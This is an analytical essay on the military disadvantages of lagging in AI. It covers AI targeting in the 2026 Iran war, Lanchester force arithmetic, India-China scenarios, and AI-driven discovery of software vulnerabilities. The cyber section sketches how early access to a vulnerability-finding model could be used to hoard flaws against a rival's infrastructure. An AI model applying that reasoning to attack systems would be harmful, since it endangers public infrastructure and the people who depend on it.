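# Falling behind in military AI: why it makes a state vulnerable, and how states try to reach parity

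## What it means to lag in military AI

Military AI includes software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, steers uncrewed boats and aircraft, ranks targets, drafts plans and predicts when an engine will need repair. The United States and China lead the world in the underlying technology. Many other states are also adopting military AI, and most of them depend on foreign chips, models or cloud services.

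A state that trails a rival in fielding a military technology is a laggard relative to that rival, and the rival is the leader. South Korea can therefore lag the United States and lead North Korea at the same time.

The worry about lagging in military AI is older than today's chatbots, and much of it comes from the United States, the state in the lead. According to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), the 2018 US National Defense Strategy rested on the idea that the force quickest to adapt and field AI would have an advantage. In *Eye to eye in AI*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Nurkin and Konaev (2022) described a growing belief in the Pentagon that American forces could lose the edge they had kept since the Cold War if they fell behind.

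### The argument in four premises

The claim is that a laggard becomes vulnerable in ways that more soldiers, tanks and aircraft cannot easily make good. It needs four premises.

1. AI improves military performance. A force that has it finds, decides or strikes better than the same force without it.
2. The gain is large relative to other inputs, such as more troops, more shells or better training.
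3. The laggard cannot copy the technology in time, meaning before the leader can exploit its lead.
4. Other forces cannot substitute for it. Neither more of the old equipment nor something cheap and different closes the gap.

Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. A general might be sure that AI saves staff officers hours of work every day but doubt that the time saved decides battles.

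The first premise still needs evidence, even though it is the easiest to believe. Nurkin and Konaev point out that AI systems are brittle. They do well in stable simulations but can fail when the inputs change or when an enemy tampers with the data. Inputs change constantly in war, so results from combat are better evidence than demonstrations. Useful measures include hit rates and the time from spotting a target to striking it, compared with and without the software.

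The relevant evidence for the second premise is wars in which one side had better software and the other had more soldiers and guns. This evidence will always be hard to interpret, because AI usually comes with satellites, drones and money.

The third premise compares the time the laggard needs to catch up and the time the leader needs to turn its lead into a result. A two-year lag does little harm if the leader needs five years to exploit it, but could be fatal if the leader needs only six months. Relevant evidence includes the speed at which earlier military technologies spread, access to chips, and the gap between the best models and those anyone can download.

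Nuclear weapons, cheap drones and allies are the main possible substitutes for military AI, so they are the main tests of the fourth premise. A state whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack and retaliate may be very hard to conquer even if it lags in everything else. The premise probably depends most on whether AI could put those weapons at risk.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, makes a much stronger version of the argument. He holds that if AI progress accelerates sharply, a lead of only months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. In that scenario the third and fourth premises follow almost automatically, because a lagging state would have no time to copy anything and no substitute left. But this is a forecast about systems that no military has fielded, so it is of little use for judging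 how much a lag harms a state today.

### What AI does for an armed force

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) argues that AI is more like the combustion engine or electricity than a missile. It is a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and spreads into most activities. This makes a lag in AI harder to identify than a lag in weapons. It is easy to see that a navy has no submarines, but an army may use AI in its maintenance depots and not in its artillery.

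Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, sorted the military uses of AI into three jobs. One is directing vehicles, aircraft or swarms of drones without a human at the controls. The United States is now building the Autonomous Warfare Command around this job to unite the Pentagon's drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on guidance issued two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command. The guidance is evidence of the Pentagon's aims, but not yet of what such forces can do.

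Armed forces also use AI to process information. Horowitz's example was Project Maven, then a young American programme to automate the analysis of drone video. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built, grew out of that programme and combines intelligence from many sources. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, groups this system with Israel's Lavender and Gospel in a broad category of AI tools that armed forces have used for precision targeting in active conflicts.

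The remaining job is supporting command, where software analyses large data sets, makes forecasts and proposes or directs action. The Pentagon's current Agent Network project, for example, develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result.

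In practice these jobs overlap. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, describes Maven as the Pentagon's flagship platform for both intelligence and command and control. Maven began as a tool for labelling video and now helps to run operations. A lagging state that looks only at its rival's drones may therefore miss much of the gap.

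### The AI stack

All three jobs rest on the same set of layers, which practitioners call the AI stack. Lists of these layers vary slightly. Mondaq's *US Executive Order Propels American AI Exports* summarises the list in the July 2025 order as hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications. For military purposes, it helps to separate the chips from the data centres that house them.

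Military AI depends first on chips. Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, done on specialised processors, and the processing power they supply is called compute. Horowitz noted that running a finished algorithm takes far less compute than training one. A state might therefore be able to use a model it could never have trained. Running a large model can still take a lot of compute, though. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many to run on a laptop in the field.

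Data centres house the chips and need a great deal of electricity. Most users reach them through cloud services that a handful of companies sell. Their locations are also known, which makes them easier to attack. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes how Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the war that began in February 2026, the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

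Models are trained AI systems, and the most capable general ones at a given time are called frontier models. Some, such as Kimi K3, are open-weight, meaning anyone with the hardware can download the trained parameters and run them without asking the maker each time. Others stay on the maker's servers, so the maker can cut off a customer's access.

Armed forces have data that technology companies lack, such as radar returns, drone footage and repair logs. This data is used to train military AI systems, and a state that has fought recently has more of it. Applications such as Maven form the top layer and make the layers below, including the data, usable by soldiers.

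Sovereign AI is AI that a state can develop, run or control without another state's consent. A state can control one layer, however, and depend on others for the rest. Gupta observes that South Korea's national project builds its own model but runs it on chips from the American company Nvidia. For this reason Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, ask which capabilities a state controls, at which layer, and at what cost, rather than treating sovereignty in AI as a single condition. That is a better question than whether a country "has" sovereign AI.

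### Who counts as a middle power

Here, a middle power means a state with substantial military and industrial capacity that cannot build and control the whole AI stack alone. The term includes India, South Korea, France, Britain and Ukraine, but excludes the United States and China, which together control about nine-tenths of the relevant computing power.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that international relations scholars have never agreed on a definition of "middle power". Some go by military and material strength, others by regional influence, conduct in international institutions or how a state describes itself. Writers on AI governance such as Anton Leicht use the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the two frontier countries. Schwab and colleagues think this definition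 relies too much on economics, because it excludes states like Kenya and Nigeria whose rules for AI may matter. They ask only whether a jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer and whether it influences how others' models are used. France and Canada are still borderline cases, because France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train general models, though below the study's compute threshold.

Their choice makes sense for a study of regulation, but a definition used to study war has to include the capacity to fight. That makes France's position clearer. France has nuclear weapons and a serious AI company, but it still does not control the whole AI stack.

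### Inventing, fielding and using well

A country can lag in military AI in three ways. It can lag in inventing the technology, when others make the breakthroughs; in fielding it, when the technology exists at home but has not reached the troops; or in using it well, when the troops have it but fight much as they did before.

Horowitz's best example is the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. Because the Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, it saw carriers mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, worked out that a carrier was a mobile airfield and overtook Britain in using them.

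The United States leads in AI but lags in fielding it. American companies make many of the best models, yet Microsoft took 18 months to bring GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to the government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The lag persists in office work, where an American official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) said that 20 minutes with a paid AI subscription at home did the work of four hours on government systems. This is weak evidence because it comes from one anonymous person, but *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a publication of the US Army War College, also argues that American weapons procurement cannot match the speed at which China and Russia adapt.

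A lag in inventing is the most expensive to close, and few middle powers can hope to close it. Fielding and use depend more on a state's own procurement rules, training and promotions. A state without a frontier developer has more room to catch up than AI rankings suggest if most of the military gain comes from using AI well, but much less if it comes from having the newest model.

### Equal equipment and equal outcomes

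Parity is similarly ambiguous. For assessing vulnerability, a state has parity when it can deny its rival a usable advantage, even if the two don't own the same things, as the everyday sense of the word requires.

A military's success does not always match the quality of its equipment. Horowitz writes that every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move and mass its forces quickly. Its neighbours had equal equipment and did worse. A state with a weak air force, meanwhile, may keep a stronger neighbour's aircraft away with ground-based missiles. Sometimes, though, outcomes do change with equipment. Machine guns favoured the attacker when only one side had them, but once both sides had them, along with barbed wire, the result was the stalemate of the First World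 War.

Either kind of parity is difficult to measure in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rival governments are likely to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) proposes four measures of national power in AI agents: the compute available to run them, the ability to keep pace with new generations of frontier models, the breadth of capability across the last three generations, and the total number of frontier models across all generations. These measures are reasonable, but they are all inputs, and a state could score badly on each of them and still deny its rival a victory.

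### How the United States now defines the race

The leader, the United States, has chosen to measure itself by speed. On 9 January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued a six-page AI strategy memo. In it Hegseth calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future", concludes that "speed wins", and orders officials to treat cycle times and adoption rates as decisive variables. Seven projects are meant to set the pace. Each has a single accountable leader, reports progress monthly and must give a first demonstration within six months. A Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not set by statute.

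The most concrete order, under the heading "AI Model Parity", requires the department's AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release. Meeting that deadline becomes a primary criterion in buying models. Parity here means that soldiers get the models available to paying civilians within a month, rather than that the military matches China.

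Hegseth accepts that this carries risks, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Ariga (2026), in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, calls this outlook "capability acceleration". She objects that it measures success by how quickly tools reach the field, when reliability and legal soundness should count too. This is a strong objection if AI is as brittle as Nurkin and Konaev describe, because a military that deploys tools quickly may also be quick to deploy flawed ones.

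So far, the Pentagon has been slower to add new AI models than it aims to be. It opened GenAI.mil, its internal portal for commercial AI, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials promised that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI expected to join in early July. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that both products went live on 31 August. This delay is only indirect evidence about the 30-day target, because the portal was admitting new vendors for the first time, which involved months of security testing. Later updates may go through much faster.

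Adoption has been quick. More than two million people used GenAI.mil in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), out of a workforce of about three million. User counts don't measure how much better they fight as a result.

If the Pentagon meets the 30-day rule, a rival whose procurement takes five years will always be fielding models that are many generations old. But the rule concerns models already on public sale, and a French or Indian ministry can often buy the same model on the day of release if Washington and the company allow it. To that extent, the American lead lies in compute, data, the work of fitting models into operations, and the power to decide who else may buy.

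## How a lag becomes a disadvantage in battle, and whether numbers can make up for it

Better software can help a force hit targets before they move and see more of its enemy than the enemy sees of it. How much this helps depends on what the targets are and how many more units the slower side can field.

### Where AI saves time

American doctrine divides the kill chain into six steps: find a possible target, fix its position, track it, choose how to attack it, strike it and assess the result. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others.

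AI helps find targets mainly by increasing the amount of imagery that can be searched. Drones and satellites record far more than analysts can watch, but software can go through all of it and pick out the few images that seem to show a launcher or a command post. It can also combine sources, which helps to pinpoint and track a target. A faint radio signal or a blurred image may mean little on its own, but the two together may be enough to act on if they come from the same wood at the same minute. In the 2026 US-Israeli war on Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Maven Smart System merged radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target and proposed attack routes and munitions.

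The largest reported savings are in that planning step. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes officers planning strikes by clicking and dragging in one program, which turns hours or days of work into minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the American campaign, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, repeats that claim and adds that, on defence, threat warnings reached American cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. These are commanders' claims about their own systems, and "processes" may mean single steps in the chain.

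Speeding up one step of a strike speeds up the whole chain by a smaller factor. Suppose a force needs 20 minutes to spot and confirm a target, 60 to plan and approve the strike, and 20 for the missile to fly. Cutting planning and approval to one minute makes that step 60 times faster, but it makes the whole chain only about 2.4 times faster, from 100 minutes to 41.

That extra speed can still matter a great deal if the target moves. Suppose a mobile launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that it is still there after t minutes is e^(−t/30), which is about 25% after 41 minutes and 4% after 100, so the faster side gets about seven times as many useful shots from the same sightings. Extra speed gains very little against a runway, which stays in place, and almost nothing against a crew that leaves after five minutes, before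 even the faster side can strike.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, whose crews fired and drove off within minutes. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any of the launchers.

A slower side's orders, like its target data, can go out of date. If a brigade takes eight hours to collect reports, agree a plan and send it out, and its enemy changes position every four, the brigade's orders will be based on positions the enemy has already left. Its units then either carry out an outdated plan or wait for a new one, and their late response to one move delays their response to the next. The slower side can remedy this without software by letting junior commanders act on what they see, provided it has trained them to do so.

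### How many more units a laggard needs

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for the rate at which two forces destroy each other. They are crude, but they can be used to estimate how many extra units would offset a given gap in quality.

Let A be the number of units the leader has and B the number the laggard has. Each of the leader's units destroys a enemy units per hour, and each of the laggard's destroys b. If both sides can see what they are shooting at, then

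dB/dt = −aA
dA/dt = −bB

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight. If aA² = bB², the two sides wipe each other out, which counts as a draw. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers. The numbers are squared because a side that doubles its numbers both fires twice as much and spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many units.

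A force outnumbered three to one therefore needs units nine times as effective to fight to a draw. This favors a lagging state with many soldiers. If AI made each of the leader's units four times as effective, the lagging state could draw with twice as many units. Even if AI made them ten times as effective, the lagging state would need only about 3.2 times as many.

The laggard does worse if it cannot find its enemy. Suppose the leader still aims, but the laggard can only fire into areas where it thinks the leader's units are. Then

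dB/dt = −aA
dA/dt = −bAB

The extra A appears because blind fire hits more units when more are in the area. The same steps as before give a draw when aA = bB²/2.

If A = 1,000, a = 0.01 and b = 0.000002, the left side is 10, so B² must be 10 million and B about 3,160. A laggard that could aim as well as the leader would need only 1,000 units. When the laggard fires blind, each of its units starts the fight destroying the enemy at a fifth of the leader's rate (b times A is 0.002, compared with 0.01 for a). With aimed fire, that gap would require about 2,240 units. The other 900 or so are needed because blind fire becomes less effective as targets thin out. The leader can also widen the gap without a new weapon by spreading its units over more ground.

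| How the laggard fires | Units it needs to draw with 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Aimed, as effective as the leader | 1,000 |
| Aimed, one-fifth as effective | about 2,240 |
| At areas, starting at one-fifth as effective | about 3,160 |
| At areas, with the leader spread over four times the ground | about 6,320 |

All these figures hold only if the laggard's units fight at the same time. With aimed fire on both sides, 3,000 units that arrive together have a strength proportional to 3,000², or 9 million. If they arrive as three groups of 1,000, one after another, the total is only 3 million. The leader's 1,000 units then need to be three times as effective as the laggard's to draw, instead of nine times. Destroying the bridges that reinforcements must cross can therefore help the leader as much as tripling the effectiveness of every unit it has.

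The equations treat all units on a side as identical, always in range and never short of ammunition, and they keep effectiveness constant. They also leave out retreats, digging in and reinforcements, whereas real armies usually stop fighting long before their last unit is gone. The area-fire version works only if the laggard knows roughly where to shoot. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) compared the basic versions with daily records from two large Second World War battles and found that none fitted particularly well. The values of a and b used here are illustrative. The equations are more useful for seeing which changes matter most than for predicting who wins.

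### Sawhney's ten-day war

In *The Last War*, Pravin Sawhney (2022), a former Indian Army officer who edits the defence magazine FORCE, describes in detail how a state that lags in military AI might lose despite having a very large army. He argues that India could lose a war with China within ten days, along with Ladakh and Arunachal Pradesh, the territories at either end of the disputed border.

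In Sawhney's scenario, China would begin with cyber attacks that disrupt civilian life, slow India's mobilisation and cut headquarters off from their units. It would destroy or jam Indian satellites. Missiles would then crater runways and blow up fuel and ammunition stores, so that aircraft would lack supplies even if the runways were repaired. China would also destroy the bridges over the Brahmaputra river, stranding much of the Indian Army's heavy equipment on the south side. Within 48 hours China would control the air, and its aircraft, rockets and drones would then attack an army that had lost some of its surveillance and had no air cover.

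Sawhney concludes that conventional forces would be at a huge disadvantage and that the courage of individual soldiers would make no difference. This is nearly the strongest form of the claim that numbers cannot make up for a lag. He therefore advises India to seek peace with China and Pakistan while it builds up the capabilities it has neglected.

His main analogy is the 1991 Gulf War, in which American networks connected sensors to guided weapons. It is the best candidate among modern wars for an example of technology defeating numbers. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world, with thousands of tanks and recent experience of a long war against Iran. The coalition bombed it for more than five weeks and then defeated it on the ground in about 100 hours. The American political scientist Stephen Biddle, in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), puts the attackers' deaths at fewer than 240,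 or less than one in 3,000.

But Iraq was in an unusually bad position. It fought in open desert, without allies, against a coalition that had spent months building up its forces nearby. Even so, the American commander declared air supremacy only after ten days, as long as Sawhney allows for the whole war. And less than a tenth of the munitions that coalition aircraft dropped were guided.

It is also unclear how much of Sawhney's scenario depends on AI. In his account, AI-based modelling helps China work out how many missiles it needs, and autonomous missiles select how to destroy an air defence unit. But most of the damage comes from accurate missiles, jamming and anti-satellite weapons, and he notes that most Indian targets are static and well mapped. China could still crater the runways without AI. The scenario is therefore weaker evidence about a lag in AI than the book's subtitle, *How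 AI Will Shape India's Final Showdown With China*, suggests.

Lieutenant General H. S. Panag, who once led the Indian Army's Northern Command, reviewed Sawhney's book in ThePrint's *China is preparing for a full-spectrum AI war*. He takes the danger seriously and puts India about a decade behind China on land, at sea and in the air, and nearly 15 years behind in cyber, space and electronic warfare. But he disagrees with Sawhney about the timing. He thinks the Chinese capabilities described in the book would take another decade to mature, and full AI-driven warfare a decade more. He also thinks India could fight China to a stalemate if it used that first decade for reform, and cites Ukraine's reforms after 2014 as a precedent. Panag's timetable, unlike Sawhney's, implies that a state that has fallen behind still has time to respond.

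More recent evidence supports Sawhney's view of which side is ahead. Lalwani (2026), in *The Evolving China-India Military Balance*, told a US congressional commission that the balance on the border significantly favours China. After the clashes of 2020, India sent up to 60,000 extra troops to the border and China sent perhaps 20,000. These larger reinforcements have not given India the advantage, partly because China can bring up more troops quickly. China has spent two decades building roads, railways and airfields on the Tibetan plateau, and its troops approach the border over fairly flat ground, while Indian troops have to climb. The Indian Army estimates that Chinese troops in garrisons 100 to 150 km away could reach the border within two or three hours, according to Tarapore (2026), in *Tactical Successes and Strategic Challenges in Indian Defense Policy*.

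China's long-range rocket artillery also far outranges India's, at 300 to 500 km against 75 km by Lalwani's figures. China increased its missile brigades in the region from four in 2020 to nine in 2025. In a wargame that Lalwani played about two years before the testimony, the Chinese team used missiles and rockets to break up roads, airfields and tunnels, and kept Indian reinforcements from reaching the battlefield. India's air force in the region flew fewer than half its normal sorties, and the Indian team found no effective counter. The result is consistent with the arithmetic of forces that arrive piecemeal, but it comes from a single game and depended on what the designers assumed about missile accuracy and repair times.

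Neither Lalwani nor Tarapore attributes China's lead mainly to AI. Lalwani lists better-integrated command and surveillance networks among China's strengths, alongside missiles, logistics, cyber and air power, and mentions AI mostly as something India might adopt in response. Tarapore expects a war in the high Himalayas to depend on ground forces holding rugged terrain, so a desert war decided largely from the air is a poor comparison. Lalwani adds that thin air at high altitude limits the payloads of Chinese jets too, and that China keeps most of its forces facing east. On this evidence, Sawhney is right that India would start such a war at a serious disadvantage, but his ten-day estimate is much more doubtful.

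### The May 2025 India-Pakistan conflict

In May 2025, India fought a four-day conflict with Pakistan, which used Chinese equipment. India struck nine sites in Pakistan on 7 May after a terrorist attack, and the two sides then exchanged air, missile and drone attacks until they agreed to a ceasefire.

India had the larger force, but it lost aircraft on the first night. Tarapore gives several reasons. India had decided to hit only terrorist sites, so it left Pakistan's air defences alone, contrary to normal doctrine. Indian intelligence had underestimated the range of the Chinese-made PL-15 missile. Pakistan also had better command and control in the air, with secure data links between its sensors and its fighters, and an Indian Air Force assessment reportedly reached a similar conclusion. According to Lalwani, a senior Indian general said Pakistan also received "live inputs" from Beijing.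 Lalwani counts the slow transfer of data from sensors to shooters among the Indian weaknesses the conflict exposed.

This engagement shows how a slow or incomplete network can cancel an advantage in numbers, at least for one night. Pakistan was ahead of India in the part of the kill chain that mattered in that engagement, though not in general. It is harder to say how much this lead mattered compared with India's decision to spare Pakistan's air defences. Neither account singles out AI, as opposed to data links and longer-range missiles.

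India then changed its tactics. Over the next three days it used long-range missiles and loitering munitions, which circle before they strike, to hit at least eleven Pakistani air bases without sending pilots across the border. Its own air defences, linked by an Indian-built command network, stopped most of Pakistan's return fire. Tarapore concludes that India largely prevailed at the tactical level, whereas Lalwani writes that Pakistan fought India to a perceived "draw". They probably disagree because they give different weight to the first night. Either way, India recovered within days because it already had other effective weapons. A state without them would have had to keep fighting as India had on the first night.

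Tarapore warns against judging China's forces by Pakistan's performance, because Pakistan uses lower-performance versions of Chinese equipment and has fewer sensors to connect. According to Lalwani, Indian strategists recognised that the weaknesses exposed in May 2025 would be devastating in a fight with China. Lalwani also thinks Chinese support could cancel India's conventional advantages over Pakistan in a short war. In a long war, India's greater size would have more time to affect the outcome.

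### AI targeting in the 2026 war on Iran

The war that began on 28 February 2026 is the largest test so far of AI in targeting, and Iran was clearly the laggard. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every minute and a half, and more than 13,000 within 38 days. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the opening attacks.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that CENTCOM used Anthropic's model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven has since spread widely. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported more than 100,000 users in September.

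It is hard to tell from these figures how much the software contributed. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and planners usually have a long list of fixed targets ready before an opening attack. The count of targets struck combines those with targets that software found on the day. The comparison with 2003 is also between different forces attacking different countries. The pace then fell to an average of about 320 targets a day, which suggests that something other than finding targets soon set the limit, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". By then, faster software for finding the same kinds of targets would have added little.

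Speed also did harm. On the first day a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's figures. Years earlier, American intelligence had classified the site as military. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of American press reports, describes how that classification went uncorrected. Satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but they recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

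People disagree about how far AI was to blame. Semafor's sources blame humans who worked from old information, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. O'Connor cites other press reports that list over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. These accounts agree that the data were out of date, and differ mainly over whether anyone should have expected the software to detect this. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by late November.

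A slower force with the same database might well have hit the school too, but it would have had more time to check. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which simply copies current military tasks can speed up the errors in them. Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. This check is the last step of the kill chain, and a count of strikes leaves it out. More automation could also help catch errors. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a human. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

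The war had large military results but has achieved much less politically. Cooper says that the United States met its objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region. But Khamenei's son now leads Iran. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but by 23 November talks had stalled and both sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The United States was blockading Iranian ports, while Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz and was still claiming attacks on shipping there. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

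Being behind left Iran open to enormous damage, including the loss of its leader on the first day, and more tanks probably would not have prevented that. But it did not make Iran give in. Iran could still threaten tankers in a narrow strait next to its own coast, which is far easier than winning an air war. If parity means denying a rival a usable advantage, Iran has achieved some of it, though with terrible losses and partly thanks to geography that most states lack.

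### Biddle's objection

In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle makes the best-known argument against treating any of these wars as a contest of equipment. He argues that since about 1918 the outcome of land battles has depended mainly on force employment, meaning how armies use what they have. Armies that fight well follow what he calls the modern system. They use cover and concealment, spread out, and move in small groups while other troops fire to keep the enemy under cover. In defence they arrange their positions in depth and hold back reserves. Weapons have become far more lethal since 1918, but most of the extra lethality falls on troops who expose themselves, so new technology harms badly trained armies more than it helps whoever owns it.

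One of Biddle's cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when British armoured divisions failed to break through a deep German defence near Caen despite their great superiority in tanks and aircraft. Another is the Gulf War. *Victory Misunderstood* draws on computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which a small American armoured force destroyed a much larger Iraqi Republican Guard force. When the simulated Iraqis prepared their positions properly and had warning of the attack, American losses rose sharply, even though the Americans kept all their technology. Biddle concluded that the one-sided result required both American technology and Iraqi mistakes. On that account, Sawhney's analogy holds only if India would fight as badly as Iraq did.

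The more recent wars give Biddle some support. India lost aircraft, then changed tactics and did much better a day or two later with the same equipment. Iran preserved enough of its forces through more than 13,000 strikes to keep attacking. Lanchester's a and b depend on training and tactics as well as machines, so a lagging state can lower the leader's a by hiding and spreading out its forces, without buying anything.

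The modern system depends on hiding, and AI may make hiding much harder. A platoon in a wood was safe from most aircraft in 1991, but it may not be safe from drones that watch the wood for a week while software compares each image with the last. The platoon could spread out further, but an army that spreads out far enough to survive may be unable to gather for an attack, which gives the state ahead in AI an advantage even if it destroys very little. Roads and railways cannot be hidden at all. Infantry in India's northeast, however skilled, need the ones that run through the strip of land, about 14 miles wide, that connects the region to the rest of the country.

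It is unclear whether militaries will get better at finding targets faster than they get better at hiding them. Tunnels, decoys and jamming can all defeat sensors, and a recognition system trained on one kind of camouflage may fail against another. Biddle's view is also closer to the case for AI than it looks, because using AI well is part of force employment. Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends more on how broadly a force integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first. They add that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. A leading state that buys the best models but uses them in only a few offices may have a smaller advantage than its budget suggests.

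In these equations, with the illustrative figures above, a laggard that learned to find and hit the enemy as well as the leader does would gain as much as it would by tripling its army, and this may well be cheaper. Extra soldiers and tanks are worth most to a state that can already see its targets and can get the added forces to the front together.

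## Weakness outside the battlefield: cyber attack and nuclear forces

A state that lags in AI may be exposed to cyber attack and to the tracking of its nuclear missiles, even if its army is strong. Extra soldiers and tanks can make up for part of a lag on the battlefield, but they cannot repair the software that runs a power grid or hide a nuclear missile from a satellite.

### A few months' lead in finding software flaws

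Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider read the program's data or take control of it. The program's maker fixes a vulnerability by writing a patch, which each user then has to install. Until a user installs it, anyone who knows of the vulnerability can exploit it in that user's copy of the program.

Finding serious software flaws used to take specialists months or years. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites earlier research which found that privately discovered flaws stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years. AI has made finding them much faster and cheaper. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous for public release. Through Project Glasswing,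 it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software before anyone else had a similar model.

A government could use the same head start to attack. Suppose it gets such a model five months before its rival. It can search the software that the rival's ministries, railways and armed forces use, and keep the flaws it finds secret. For those five months the rival has no equally good way to look for them. If it then takes four months to find the flaws and write and install patches, it will have been exposed for nine months. The period of exposure is roughly the delay in access plus the time needed for repairs, so a state that had the model from the first day but took nine months over repairs would be exposed for just as long.

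The two sides often run the same commercial software, which limits the leader's advantage. If American companies patch an operating system to protect American banks, Chinese and Indian users can install the patch too. A leader that keeps a flaw secret leaves its own users exposed to it. But these patches don't protect military software that the laggard wrote itself. Publishing a patch can also alert attackers to the flaw, which they can then exploit on machines that haven't been updated.

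Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that because Chinese and Russian companies have no early access to Mythos for defence, their software will still have unpatched vulnerabilities when hackers get equally capable models. America's allies are in a better position, but European governments were sidelined when Anthropic chose its partners, and the article predicts that they will become more dependent on the United States.

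### Who gains from the same model

Defenders can use these models to find and fix many vulnerabilities when they control the code and have the staff to repair it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview.

Repairs have been far slower in open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers. Anthropic estimated in its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. When Garrity checked the public record in September for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Anthropic listed 26,153 findings. Its ledger showed 202 of them as fixed and its dashboard showed 421, less than 2% in either case.

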